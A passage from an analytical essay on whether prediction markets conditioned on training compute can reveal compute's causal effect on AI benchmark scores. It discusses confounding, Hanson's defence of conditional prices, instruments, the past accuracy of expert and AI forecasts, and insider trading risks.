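A factor that affects both the size of the run and the score is called a confounder, and several are likely in a market on compute. Developers that can pay for 10^28 FLOP probably also have better researchers, algorithms and data. Investors fund companies whose early models do well, and those companies spend the money on staff as well as chips. Larger models also tend to come out later, when everybody's methods have improved.

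*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the size of some of these factors. It uses scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fits the log-odds of each score to the model's training compute, developer and release period. With developer and period held fixed, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

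Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, improvements shared by all developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek's models matched those of small developers that used 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's matched those that used about 60 times as much.

Large differences between developers bias a price gap only if they are correlated with the choice of model size, and the evidence for that is less clear. Microsoft's advantage came from efficient models, not huge ones. Mertens and colleagues estimate that developers of larger models use compute much less efficiently, but too imprecisely to rule out chance. Their coefficients for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to compute advantages of about 10, 9 and 13 times over small developers. These are also imprecise,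 but they are close together, so a market limited to those three companies might have much less confounding from the developer than the invented example does.

Even the direction of the bias can depend on a guess about compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 of this to extra compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer. They subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient than expected from its date and developer. On these figures, attributing the whole improvement to compute would slightly underestimate its effect.

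However, the calculation assumes that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4 and the rest of the fit stayed the same, compute would account for at most 2.2 of the 2.5, and the careless reading would overestimate the effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues recognise that such figures are uncertain, and they found similar patterns overall when they repeated the analysis without the models that depend on them.

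Small test runs are a confounder specific to compute markets. A training run always comes before its own score, but evidence about the score can come before the run, because developers try new methods on small models and scale up the ones that work. Suppose a laboratory has a method with an even chance of working. The model will score 60 at any size if the method works and 40 if it doesn't. The laboratory makes the large run only if the small one looks promising. Traders will then price the score at 60 with a large run and 40 with a small one, although the extra compute adds nothing. This is reverse causation, because the good result from the small run leads to the large run. Comparing the developer only with itself doesn't help, since the example already involves only one developer.

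### The dispute over conditional prices

Economists discussed this problem long before anyone proposed markets on AI. In his 2002 slides on conditional markets, Hanson warned of what he calls decision selection bias. If traders expect a decision maker to use information that the traders lack, prices may imply advice that contradicts what the traders know.

*Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) describes a likely case in real prices. On 29 January 2004, contracts on the Iowa Electronic Markets implied that the Democrats would win 55% of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards for president, 50% with John Kerry and 46% with Howard Dean. Edwards looked like the best choice, but he was behind, with about a 15% chance of the nomination, and could have caught up only by campaigning very well or because the public had warmed to his message. Either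 would also have helped him in the general election. Similarly, if a little-known developer raised the money for a 10^28 FLOP run, traders would suspect that its investors had seen something impressive.

The blogger Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, constructed an example in which all traders have the same information and agree that the decision has no effect. They are betting on whether North Korea will attack the United States with a nuclear weapon if Hillary Clinton, or Jeb Bush, wins the 2016 election. There are seven equally likely states of the world:

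| | States | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 4 | 2, one with an attack | 2, one with an attack |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 3 | 1, no attack | 2, no attack |

If someone could choose the president, the chance of an attack would be two in seven with either candidate. But an attack occurs in one of the three possible states in which Clinton wins and one of the four in which Bush wins, so the conditional prices are 33 cents for Clinton and 25 cents for Bush. Voters who followed these prices would choose Bush, even though choosing him would not make an attack less likely.

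A reader objected that the difference disappears if Kim's fate is known before the election. If he survives, the chance is one half with either candidate, and if he doesn't, it is zero. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when people trade *before* an event that affects both the decision and the outcome. This applies to a compute market, because traders may have to bet a year before the small runs that determine whether a large one goes ahead.

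dynomight reached the same conclusion independently in 2022, comparing conditional prices with medical studies that observe what patients choose to do instead of assigning treatments at random. In 2025 the blogger restated the argument more forcefully, using a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. Traders might think that the company would do better without Musk, and still bid low because a firing would suggest that the board's chair hated Musk and might wreck Tesla to wipe out his wealth.

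### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2025) argues in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* that conditional prices are more than correlations, because traders can use everything they know about causes, while a statistical model may include no causal information. He adds that if the traders and the decision maker reason the same way from the same information, they will also expect the same results from each decision. If the traders know more, the decision maker can adopt their estimates. Where people disagree about which kind of probability to use, Hanson expects the most accurate kind to win, because traders who use it will make money from everyone else.

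He is right that a conditional price need not be naive. If traders already know everything that influences a developer's choice of size, the choice tells them nothing new and the confounding disappears. In the two-laboratory example, the gap depends on how sure they are that the developer is strong:

| Traders' initial chance that the developer is strong | Price if large | Price if small | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
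| 50% | 66 | 44 | 22 |
| 80% | 68.8 | 50 | 18.8 |
| 95% | 69.7 | 56.5 | 13.2 |
| 100% | 70 | 60 | 10 |

More public information about developers therefore makes the gap more useful, but only gradually. Even traders who are 95% sure produce a gap about a third too wide, because an unexpected small run makes them doubt their judgement. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026), a critique of using markets to make decisions, observes that this kind of bias is worst when individual traders' estimates are poor. That is also when people most want a market to combine their information.

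Hanson's reply doesn't address traders who understand the causes perfectly but lack the developer's private information. The contract pays only in futures where the developer chose the large run, and the average score in those futures is 66. A trader who sells at 60, the causal estimate, loses 6 points on average when the bets stand. Competition rewards the most accurate probabilities, as Hanson says, but with a refundable contract, only accuracy in the futures where it pays is rewarded. Two readers raised related objections under his post. One used a version of the Tesla example in which a hidden enemy gets Musk fired, and the other pointed out that the argument is weakest when traders have no control over the decision.

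In his reply, he acknowledges a problem if the decision maker knows more than the traders. He recommends announcing the time of the decision, letting insiders trade, and using the prices from just before the decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices can be badly biased if people trade first, new information then arrives, and the decision follows, which is nearly the sequence that Anders_H described. He advises avoiding that sequence, if necessary by holding a separate market before each possible decision date, with waiting as one of the options.

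The two sides therefore disagree less about the theory than about how often people can meet these conditions. A board can announce when it will vote on its chief executive, but the people running an outside market on AI can't make a laboratory reveal when it will choose the size of its next run, publish its test results before then, or allow its staff to trade.

Hanson also argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that serious cases are rare. In his first example, a company's share prices with and without its current chief executive are plotted as a point on a graph. Traders know only that the point lies within an oval, while the board knows exactly where it is. Averaged over the whole oval, the share price is higher without the executive, but the market price conditional on keeping them is higher than the price conditional on dismissing them. Hanson chose the oval to produce the worst result,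 and for most of the other shapes he tried, the conditional prices favoured the same choice as the average.

That is reassuring for someone choosing between two options that cost about the same. It is less reassuring for a laboratory considering a large run that would cost billions of dollars more than a small one. In the two-laboratory example, the prices correctly indicate that the large run scores higher. But if the laboratory needs a gain of at least 15 points to justify the expense, it would go ahead because of the 22-point gap in prices, even though the true gain is only 10 points.

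### Conditioning on the developer and the date

The most obvious remedy is to open separate markets for different kinds of developer. If the exchange could label laboratories as strong or weak, it would find a gap of 10 points in each market. A reader who wanted one answer for all laboratories could then weight the prices by how common each kind is overall:

> score with a large run = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60
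>
> score with a small run = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50

Both lines must use the same weights. The plain conditional price is misleading because it weights strong laboratories at 80% in one line and 20% in the other.

A contract can't specify that a model is "strong", so an exchange would have to use the developer's name and a release window. These leave much of the variation between models unexplained. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after they allowed for the developer and the period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as models at the 10th percentile would have done with 41 times as much compute. That difference is 1.27 in log-odds, which is about the gap between scores of 35% and 65% and more than a tenfold increase in training compute would add. This variation biases the estimated effect of compute only if it is related to the size of the training run. Some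 of it probably is, because a developer will normally save its largest run for the method that did best in its tests.

A better condition might be the developer's latest small-model score on benchmark B, published before the developer chooses the size of its next model. In the example, a strong laboratory's small model scores 60 and a weak one's scores 40, so the score would show which kind the developer is. Real scores would be less informative, and developers keep many of their test results private, but a published score is easy to check and measures quality more directly than a company's name does.

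Some conditions make the estimate of compute's effect worse. dynomight warns that a market should control for causes of the decision and the outcome, but not for anything the decision changes. For example, a larger run usually involves more training text, which is part of the reason it scores higher. Two contracts that compared a large and a small run on the same amount of text would leave out that part of the benefit.

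Every added condition also multiplies the number of contracts. Ten developers, two release windows and two sizes make 40 contracts, and five more yes-or-no conditions would make 1,280. Anders_H adds that people may disagree about which confounders matter, or change their minds while the market is open. A commenter replied that the calculations can stay manageable if few of the factors influence one another, and Hanson's combined market maker could keep all the prices in one program. But traders would still have to do the research behind those prices. If the 40% chance of a 10^28 FLOP model is split evenly among ten developers and two windows, each condition has a 2% chance. With a one-year wait and 4% interest, the range of prices that nobody gains by correcting would be 67 cents wide, compared with 9 cents for the undivided market. A real market could probably support only one or two well-chosen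 conditions.

### Events outside the developer's control

Another approach is to look for what economists call an instrument, something that changes the size of the run but has no other connection with the score. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show how much difference an instrument can make with prices from the 2004 presidential election. The S&P 500 share index and a contract on President Bush's re-election tended to rise and fall together that year because bad economic news hurt both. Some commentators instead inferred that his re-election would raise share prices by about 20%.

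On election night, leaked exit polls suggested that Kerry would win. The price of the Bush contract fell from 55 to 30 and shares fell by about 1%, which implies that Bush's re-election raised share prices by about 4%. As the real results came in, the contract rose from 30 to more than 90 and shares gained 1.5%, which implies an effect of about 2.5%. News about votes had little to do with the state of the economy, so these estimates are much more believable than 20%.

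The same method could work for compute with two ordinary contracts, one on whether the developer will make the large run and one on its score whatever it does. Suppose a court unexpectedly overturns a restriction on buying chips. The chance of the large run rises from 70% to 90% for a strong laboratory and from 10% to 30% for a weak one. Traders who don't know which kind the developer is would raise the overall chance from 40% to 60% and the expected score from 54 to 56:

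> effect of the large run = (56 − 54) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = 10

This is the right answ, and finding it didn't require knowing how good the developer was. In practice, though, it would require accurately measuring a 2-cent move in the score contract's price, when the gap between buying and selling prices may be just as large.

If the event hasn't happened yet, the exchange can list contracts on it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz propose five contracts for the Edwards problem, using a scandal that might ruin his rival. For compute, the event could be the government easing a chip rule. Suppose there is an even chance of this, with the same effects on each laboratory as the court ruling. The fair prices are:

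| Label | Contract | Price |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | $1 if the developer makes the large run | $0.50 |
| P₂ | $1 if the government eases the rule and the developer makes the large run | $0.30 |
| P₃ | $1 if the government eases the rule | $0.50 |
| P₄ | One cent per point if both happen | $0.195 |
| P₅ | One cent per point if the developer makes the large run | $0.33 |

None of these contracts carries a refund. The estimate is

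> (P₄ ÷ P₃ − P₅) ÷ (P₂ ÷ P₃ − P₁) = (0.39 − 0.33) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.60

or 60 points, which is the score with a large run if somebody imposed it. Matching contracts on small runs would give 50. Strictly, these estimates apply only to developers whose decision depends on the rule. In this example they are half strong and half weak, like developers in general, but a rule that affected only weak developers would reveal little about strong ones.

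Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that small pricing errors can change the result a lot. If P₄ were one cent too high, the estimate for the large run would be 80 instead of 60, an error twice as large as the effect. They also doubt that many people would trade these contracts, since few need to insure against such events.

Another weakness of chip rules as an instrument is that they also affect how many experiments a developer can run. By Denain and Wu's estimates, final training runs are only a small part of research computing. If easier access to chips improves the developer's methods as well as enlarging its run, this calculation attributes both gains to the run and overstates the effect of its size. Tighter rules might push developers to find more efficient methods, which would make the calculation understate that effect. A better instrument would be an event that affects only one large run,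 such as a delay in connecting a new data centre to the electricity grid, but traders would rarely know about it far enough in advance to price contracts on it.

### Planned runs at several sizes

A developer that wants a reliable answer can commit in advance to training models of several sizes with the same methods and the same kind of data, and to having all of them tested. Traders would then bet on each model's score. Because every run will take place, a run's size would reveal nothing about the developer. In the two-laboratory example, the prices would be 60 for the large model and 50 for the small one, even though traders still wouldn't know which kind of laboratory they were betting on. Only bets on failed runs would be cancelled.

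If cost rises in proportion to compute, adding smaller runs at one-tenth and one-hundredth of the full size raises the total cost by only 11%. But the developer has to commit to training the largest model even if the smaller ones disappoint, because otherwise bets on the largest model would count only when the smaller ones did well. Few companies would make that commitment for a model that costs billions of dollars. They might make it for models of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but traders would then have to judge whether the same pattern holds at 10^28.

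Such a comparison also shows only what compute adds when everything else stays fixed, which is narrower than what many readers will want to know. A developer with ten times the compute would normally change its methods to make use of it. There is also reason to be cautious about extending the pattern, because Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds among the major developers' smaller models but only 0.47 among their larger ones.

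To learn the effect of compute, a developer has to set the size of some runs at random. The random audits described earlier only randomise which tests are run. Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that an organisation could randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise make, and would lose less this way than by making changes it doesn't want. A laboratory could randomly replace some of its planned large runs with small ones.

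A reader of that post asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random. The two-laboratory example indicates that they would. Of the developers that had planned a large run, 80% are strong, so with a small run they would average 56, which is the correct 10 points below 66. But if the contract covers all small runs, the few random ones only raise its price from 44 to about 44.6. The exchange would need a separate contract on randomly reduced runs, and bets on it would stand only 2.5% of the time.

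The developer also has to agree to decide by lottery. A commenter on the LessWrong post *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* gives the example of a person who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them but can't make Apple decide by lottery. A regulator or an insurer can't make an AI laboratory do so either.

### When the plain forecast is enough

Many users don't need to know what compute causes. An agency that has to be ready for the first model above 10^28 FLOP wants to know how capable that model will be, given who is likely to build it and why. If strong laboratories are more likely to build one, the forecast should reflect that, so 66 is the right forecast in the two-laboratory example and 60 would leave the agency underprepared. The same applies to an insurer setting a premium for whichever large model comes out, or an investor who learns that a company has ordered enough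 chips for a large run and wants to know what the order implies about its next model.

The plain forecast fails when the user intends to change who makes large runs. If a regulator banned large runs, the developers that would have made them would score 56 on average instead of 66. Someone who subtracted one market price from the other would expect a drop of 22 points. If the ban was meant to slow the growth of dangerous skills, they would overestimate its benefits. A government considering buying compute for a weak national laboratory would make a similar mistake if it expected a score of 66.

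Such policies can also make the forecast less accurate for everyone else. If the government unexpectedly paid for large runs at every weak laboratory, more than half of the laboratories making large runs would be weak, and the average score with a large run would fall from 66 to about 59. An agency relying on the old price would then prepare for a more capable model than it was likely to see, even though the effect of compute had not changed.

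## How accurate forecasts of evaluation results have been

Many forecasts of AI test scores have settled, but almost all were unconditional, predicting the best score by a certain date regardless of the size of the model that achieved it. Experts have also answered conditional questions about AI, but few of those have settled. Prediction markets on AI also provide a record of prices, though a limited one.

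### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The Manifold traders were waiting for AI Digest to rule on FrontierMath. AI Digest also ran a survey, and Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group probably expected faster progress than most experts did.

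Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Skill | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
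| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no progress would have been off by 40. Pimpale and colleagues' trend forecasts for early 2026 were about as accurate on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but their RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was much too low.

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it combined early forecasts that were typically too low with later ones that were typically too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a score of 24%, already above the median forecast of everyone who had answered by then. The median of the later forecasts was somewhat above the final result. The combined forecast was 40%, and it would have been lower if more people had answered early.

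The benchmark's faulty problems also helped make the forecasts accurate, because a raw score of about 40% meant solving roughly 70% of the sound problems. Respondents who judged the models' ability correctly but didn't know about the flaws would have forecast a score far too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought 75% a reasonable forecast and counted that view as a mistake, but 75% now looks like quite a good estimate of the models' mathematical ability.

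The forecast for Cybench had the largest error. Some respondents expected developers to withhold high hacking scores, so they were forecasting publication more than ability. The survey also gave respondents an outdated best score of 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast was 27 points above the listed score, and the same increase from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error.

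In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, groups of 8 to 12 people forecast the same scores: 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld. Their forecasts were closer than the survey's on Cybench and OSWorld, but they may have had the advantage of answering later.

More than a third of respondents to each AI Digest question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result. That is very close to 80%, but five results are limited evidence, especially since most people were right or wrong together on each one. Only 58% of the ranges for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contained the true figure. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

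### Trouble with the results

The organisers had written careful rules. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, they refused to count o3's early score of 71.7% because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts. They still had problems that would have caused disputes on an exchange.

The RE-Bench question covered all seven original tasks, but the winning score of 1.13 came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. The model's overall score would have been 1.04 if it had averaged 0.8 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them.

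Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 points to 12.6. A contract that paid one cent per point would already have settled on the first figure, paying out 6.3 cents too little. OSWorld's maintainers also replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web.

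The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of four dangerous abilities by the end of the year:

| Ability | Change in rating | Median chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |

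OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and dropped persuasion. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the persuasion and weapons questions would both resolve as ambiguous. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the weapons question as a "yes" in its final table, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard of giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

Including or excluding the weapons question changes the average score a lot because there are so few questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The median forecasts average 0.26 with the weapons question, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.14 without it.

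The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its year-end questions are still unresolved.

### Panels that expected too little, and one that expected too much

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups have tended to underestimate benchmark scores. In one survey, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter.

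Shorter-term forecasts have had similar trouble. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task the best model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

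Even good forecasters have underestimated AI progress in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January that METR's 50%-success time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra thought this was clearly too low. In an August post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reviewed ten other predictions and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than expected.

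Forecasters made the opposite mistake about an experiment with people. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, tested whether language models help novices with the laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly gave 153 novices either internet access alone or internet access plus language models, and counted how many completed three core tasks within eight weeks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from 77 people beforehand:

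| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the models, but a true success rate of 27% would almost never produce only four successes among 77 people. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the most about the work.

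A trader therefore can't just add a few points to every expert forecast. But if experts' errors on benchmark scores keep going in the same direction, traders can profit from correcting them, provided the market resolves soon enough.

### Being right about the score and wrong about compute

Forecasters who have been accurate on unconditional questions may not be as accurate in a market conditioned on compute. On a hypothetical benchmark, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 30%, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds. Two forecasters correctly predict that the best model a year later will score 66%.

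One forecaster expects developers to use ten times as much compute with no improvement in efficiency. Another expects twice as much compute and a fivefold gain in efficiency. Either combination multiplies effective compute by ten, so their forecasts of the best score are the same. But they disagree about what a model trained with 10^27 FLOP will score in a year. The first says 66%, and the second says 85% because they expect 50 times the effective compute.

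A survey that asks only for the best score by a given date cannot tell these two people apart, however many years it runs. To find out who understands how compute affects scores, somebody would have to collect forecasts for models of particular sizes, then learn each model's size and score. Few developers publish their compute figures, so the forecasts in even a cheap survey of this kind would be hard to resolve.

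### When experts answer conditional questions

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress, defined as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018. The participants then answered again, assuming that AI outperforms human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects.

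| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | No condition | If AI does better on month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The two groups nearly agree when both assume the condition is met. They had apparently disagreed mainly about whether AI would manage such projects, and much less about what would follow if it did. A conditional question can therefore show people what they disagree about even before it resolves.

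A high score on RE-Bench, by contrast, hardly moved either group. Many participants already expected it by 2027, which limits how much it could change their minds. If A is the acceleration and C is the high score, then

> P(A | C) ≤ P(A) ÷ P(C)

because A and C can't be more likely to occur together than A is to occur at all. A forecaster who gives the acceleration a 20% chance and the high score a 90% chance can't raise the first figure above 22% on hearing of the score. The same limit explains why a condition of 10^26 FLOP would now add almost nothing.

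Some participants also doubted that the test was relevant. One thought the high score was at least 50% likely, which would leave room for the forecast to rise to as much as 40%, but expected developers to train for the test without gaining broader skills. Another noted that RE-Bench doesn't measure novelty or open-ended planning well.

No one can yet judge whether the pilot's conditional forecasts are accurate, because their deadline is the end of 2028. Eighteen people are also too few to give precise medians, and METR warns that their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

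In one of two studies of biological risk, a condition has now been met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on a test of solving problems in virology. In July 2025, the institute announced that AI had crossed one of the study's critical thresholds early that year, although most of the experts had not expected that until 2030. In a market, misjudging the chance of the condition would have discouraged them from working on the conditional forecast at all.

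Parry and colleagues asked a similar question after the laboratory experiment, about a hypothetical repeat in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% succeeded without them. Given that result, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Estimates of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.5% for the chance of an outbreak in 2028 will be almost impossible to score even after the year ends, because a year without an outbreak is likely under all three. It would take hundreds of comparable years to tell the first two apart. Forecasts of benchmark scores are much easier to compare. If one forecaster predicts 59 and another predicts 44, a single result usually shows who was closer.

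### Choosing a condition worth asking about

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding useful conditions. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance of a distant outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The interviewer then asked which earlier events had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate, and what the new estimate would be after each one. The result is a simple tree, with events as branching points and a revised probability at the end of each branch.

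The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their views if it did or didn't happen. From this the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", which is how much learning the answer should change beliefs on average. An event that would change forecasters' views a lot therefore still scores low if it is very unlikely. The researchers also expressed this value as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the final outcome.

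A version of this measure for test scores can use the variance, the average squared distance from the expected score:

> share of uncertainty removed = P(C) × (1 − P(C)) × gap² ÷ total variance

In the example prices, P(C) is 0.40 and the two conditional forecasts differ by 15 points, so the numerator is 54. The four-rung ladder implies a variance of about 530 if a model above 10^28 FLOP is released. If the variance is the same without a release, the total is about 585. Learning whether the model will be released would then remove about 9% of the uncertainty about the top score. If P(C) were 0.05 with the same gap, it would remove only 2%.

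McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Answering their most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a poor response to them, would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction. Answering the most informative popular question would remove 0.28%, and answering one on restricting compute would remove 0.13%.

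These figures come from quick guesses, since the superforecasters spent at most a minute on each question. They also reflect what people say would change their minds, which may differ from what would make them more accurate. The method still seems worth copying on a small scale. Before paying for a market on 10^28 FLOP, a sponsor could ask a few likely traders whether a different event, such as a new training method or a particular developer's next release, would change their forecast of benchmark B more.

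### Prices on AI markets

The usual check on market prices is to group settled contracts by price and count how many in each group paid out. If the prices are well calibrated, about 70% of the contracts that traded at 70 cents should pay out. Studies of whole exchanges, like the one that found Kalshi's cheap contracts overpriced, cover hundreds of thousands of contracts.

AI contracts are much scarcer. With 50 independent contracts priced at 70 cents, chance alone would typically move the share that pays out by 6.5 percentage points in either direction. Contracts on different thresholds for the same score aren't independent, because a single result settles them all, so ten of them are closer to one test of accuracy than to ten.

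The ladders on 2026 scores don't show a consistent bias. Kalshi's February prices for the top Arena rating now look too high. An undated copy of Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* shows a 53% chance of more than 20 hours and a 45% chance of more than 21, which puts the median just above 20. If Cotra is right that 24 hours was too low, the Manifold forecast was too low as well.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) provides a larger sample, though it covers all subjects, not just AI. On 3,175 settled questions from four forecasting sites, the sites' prices or crowd forecasts had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 ten days earlier. These scores are low, but about half the questions in the larger collection had a price within five points of 0 or 100, so they were nearly decided already. A contract priced at 60 cents has an expected Brier score of 0.24 even when the price is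 exactly right. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are for contracts on AI scores a year or more ahead, when the outcome is still very uncertain.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could supply some of the trading that these markets lack. Alur, Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that their system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters.

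Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus has compared people and AI systems on the same new questions. Its head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question that settles as "yes" is

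> 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ human team's probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026, the average was −1.25, or about 1% lower, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. With 99 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the whole tournament, although they were about events only weeks or months away.

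On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see a recent price. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, did significantly worse than copying that price would have, and none did reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Without a price, ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the leading systems' tools, did barely better than answering 50% every time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) similarly found that Claude models given only the text of a Polymarket question did slightly better than always forecasting the average rate of "yes" answers.

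AI systems' results on well-traded questions probably overstate how well they would forecast in a new market on compute and test scores, because that market would have no good price to copy. The systems would have to find and weigh the evidence themselves, and developers keep much of it secret.

AI forecasts are cheap, however. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one by the company FutureSearch that took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, forecasting all 1,280 combinations of developer, release window, size and other conditions in the earlier example would cost a sponsor about $10,000. Human traders would never research so many. The sponsor could use the forecasts to set an automated market maker's opening prices, although tying up money until a contract settles would still be a cost.

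A user can also ask an AI system what effect a larger training run would have, rather than what to expect if a developer chooses one. FutureSearch added this kind of question to its service after its staff read a draft of the Astral Codex Ten article. A laboratory might find the answer more useful than a market price distorted by the developer's reasons for choosing a large run. But the laboratory could check the answer only if a developer trained comparable models at different sizes and published their scores.

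## Insiders, manipulation and decisions based on the price

Laboratory staff see a model's scores months before release and know how much compute it took, so they are the best-informed potential traders. An engineer who has seen a large new model score 70 on benchmark B can buy the example contract at 55 cents and expect to make about 15 cents on each if the bets stand.

Some of the same people can also change the result. The rules for the example question let the developer choose the reasoning setting. That setting alone changed GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by about 45 points, so the developer could move a scalar contract by about 45 cents. Timing matters too. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi will check Arena's leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December and Polymarket will check it at noon. A new leader that appears between the two checks will affect only Polymarket's result.

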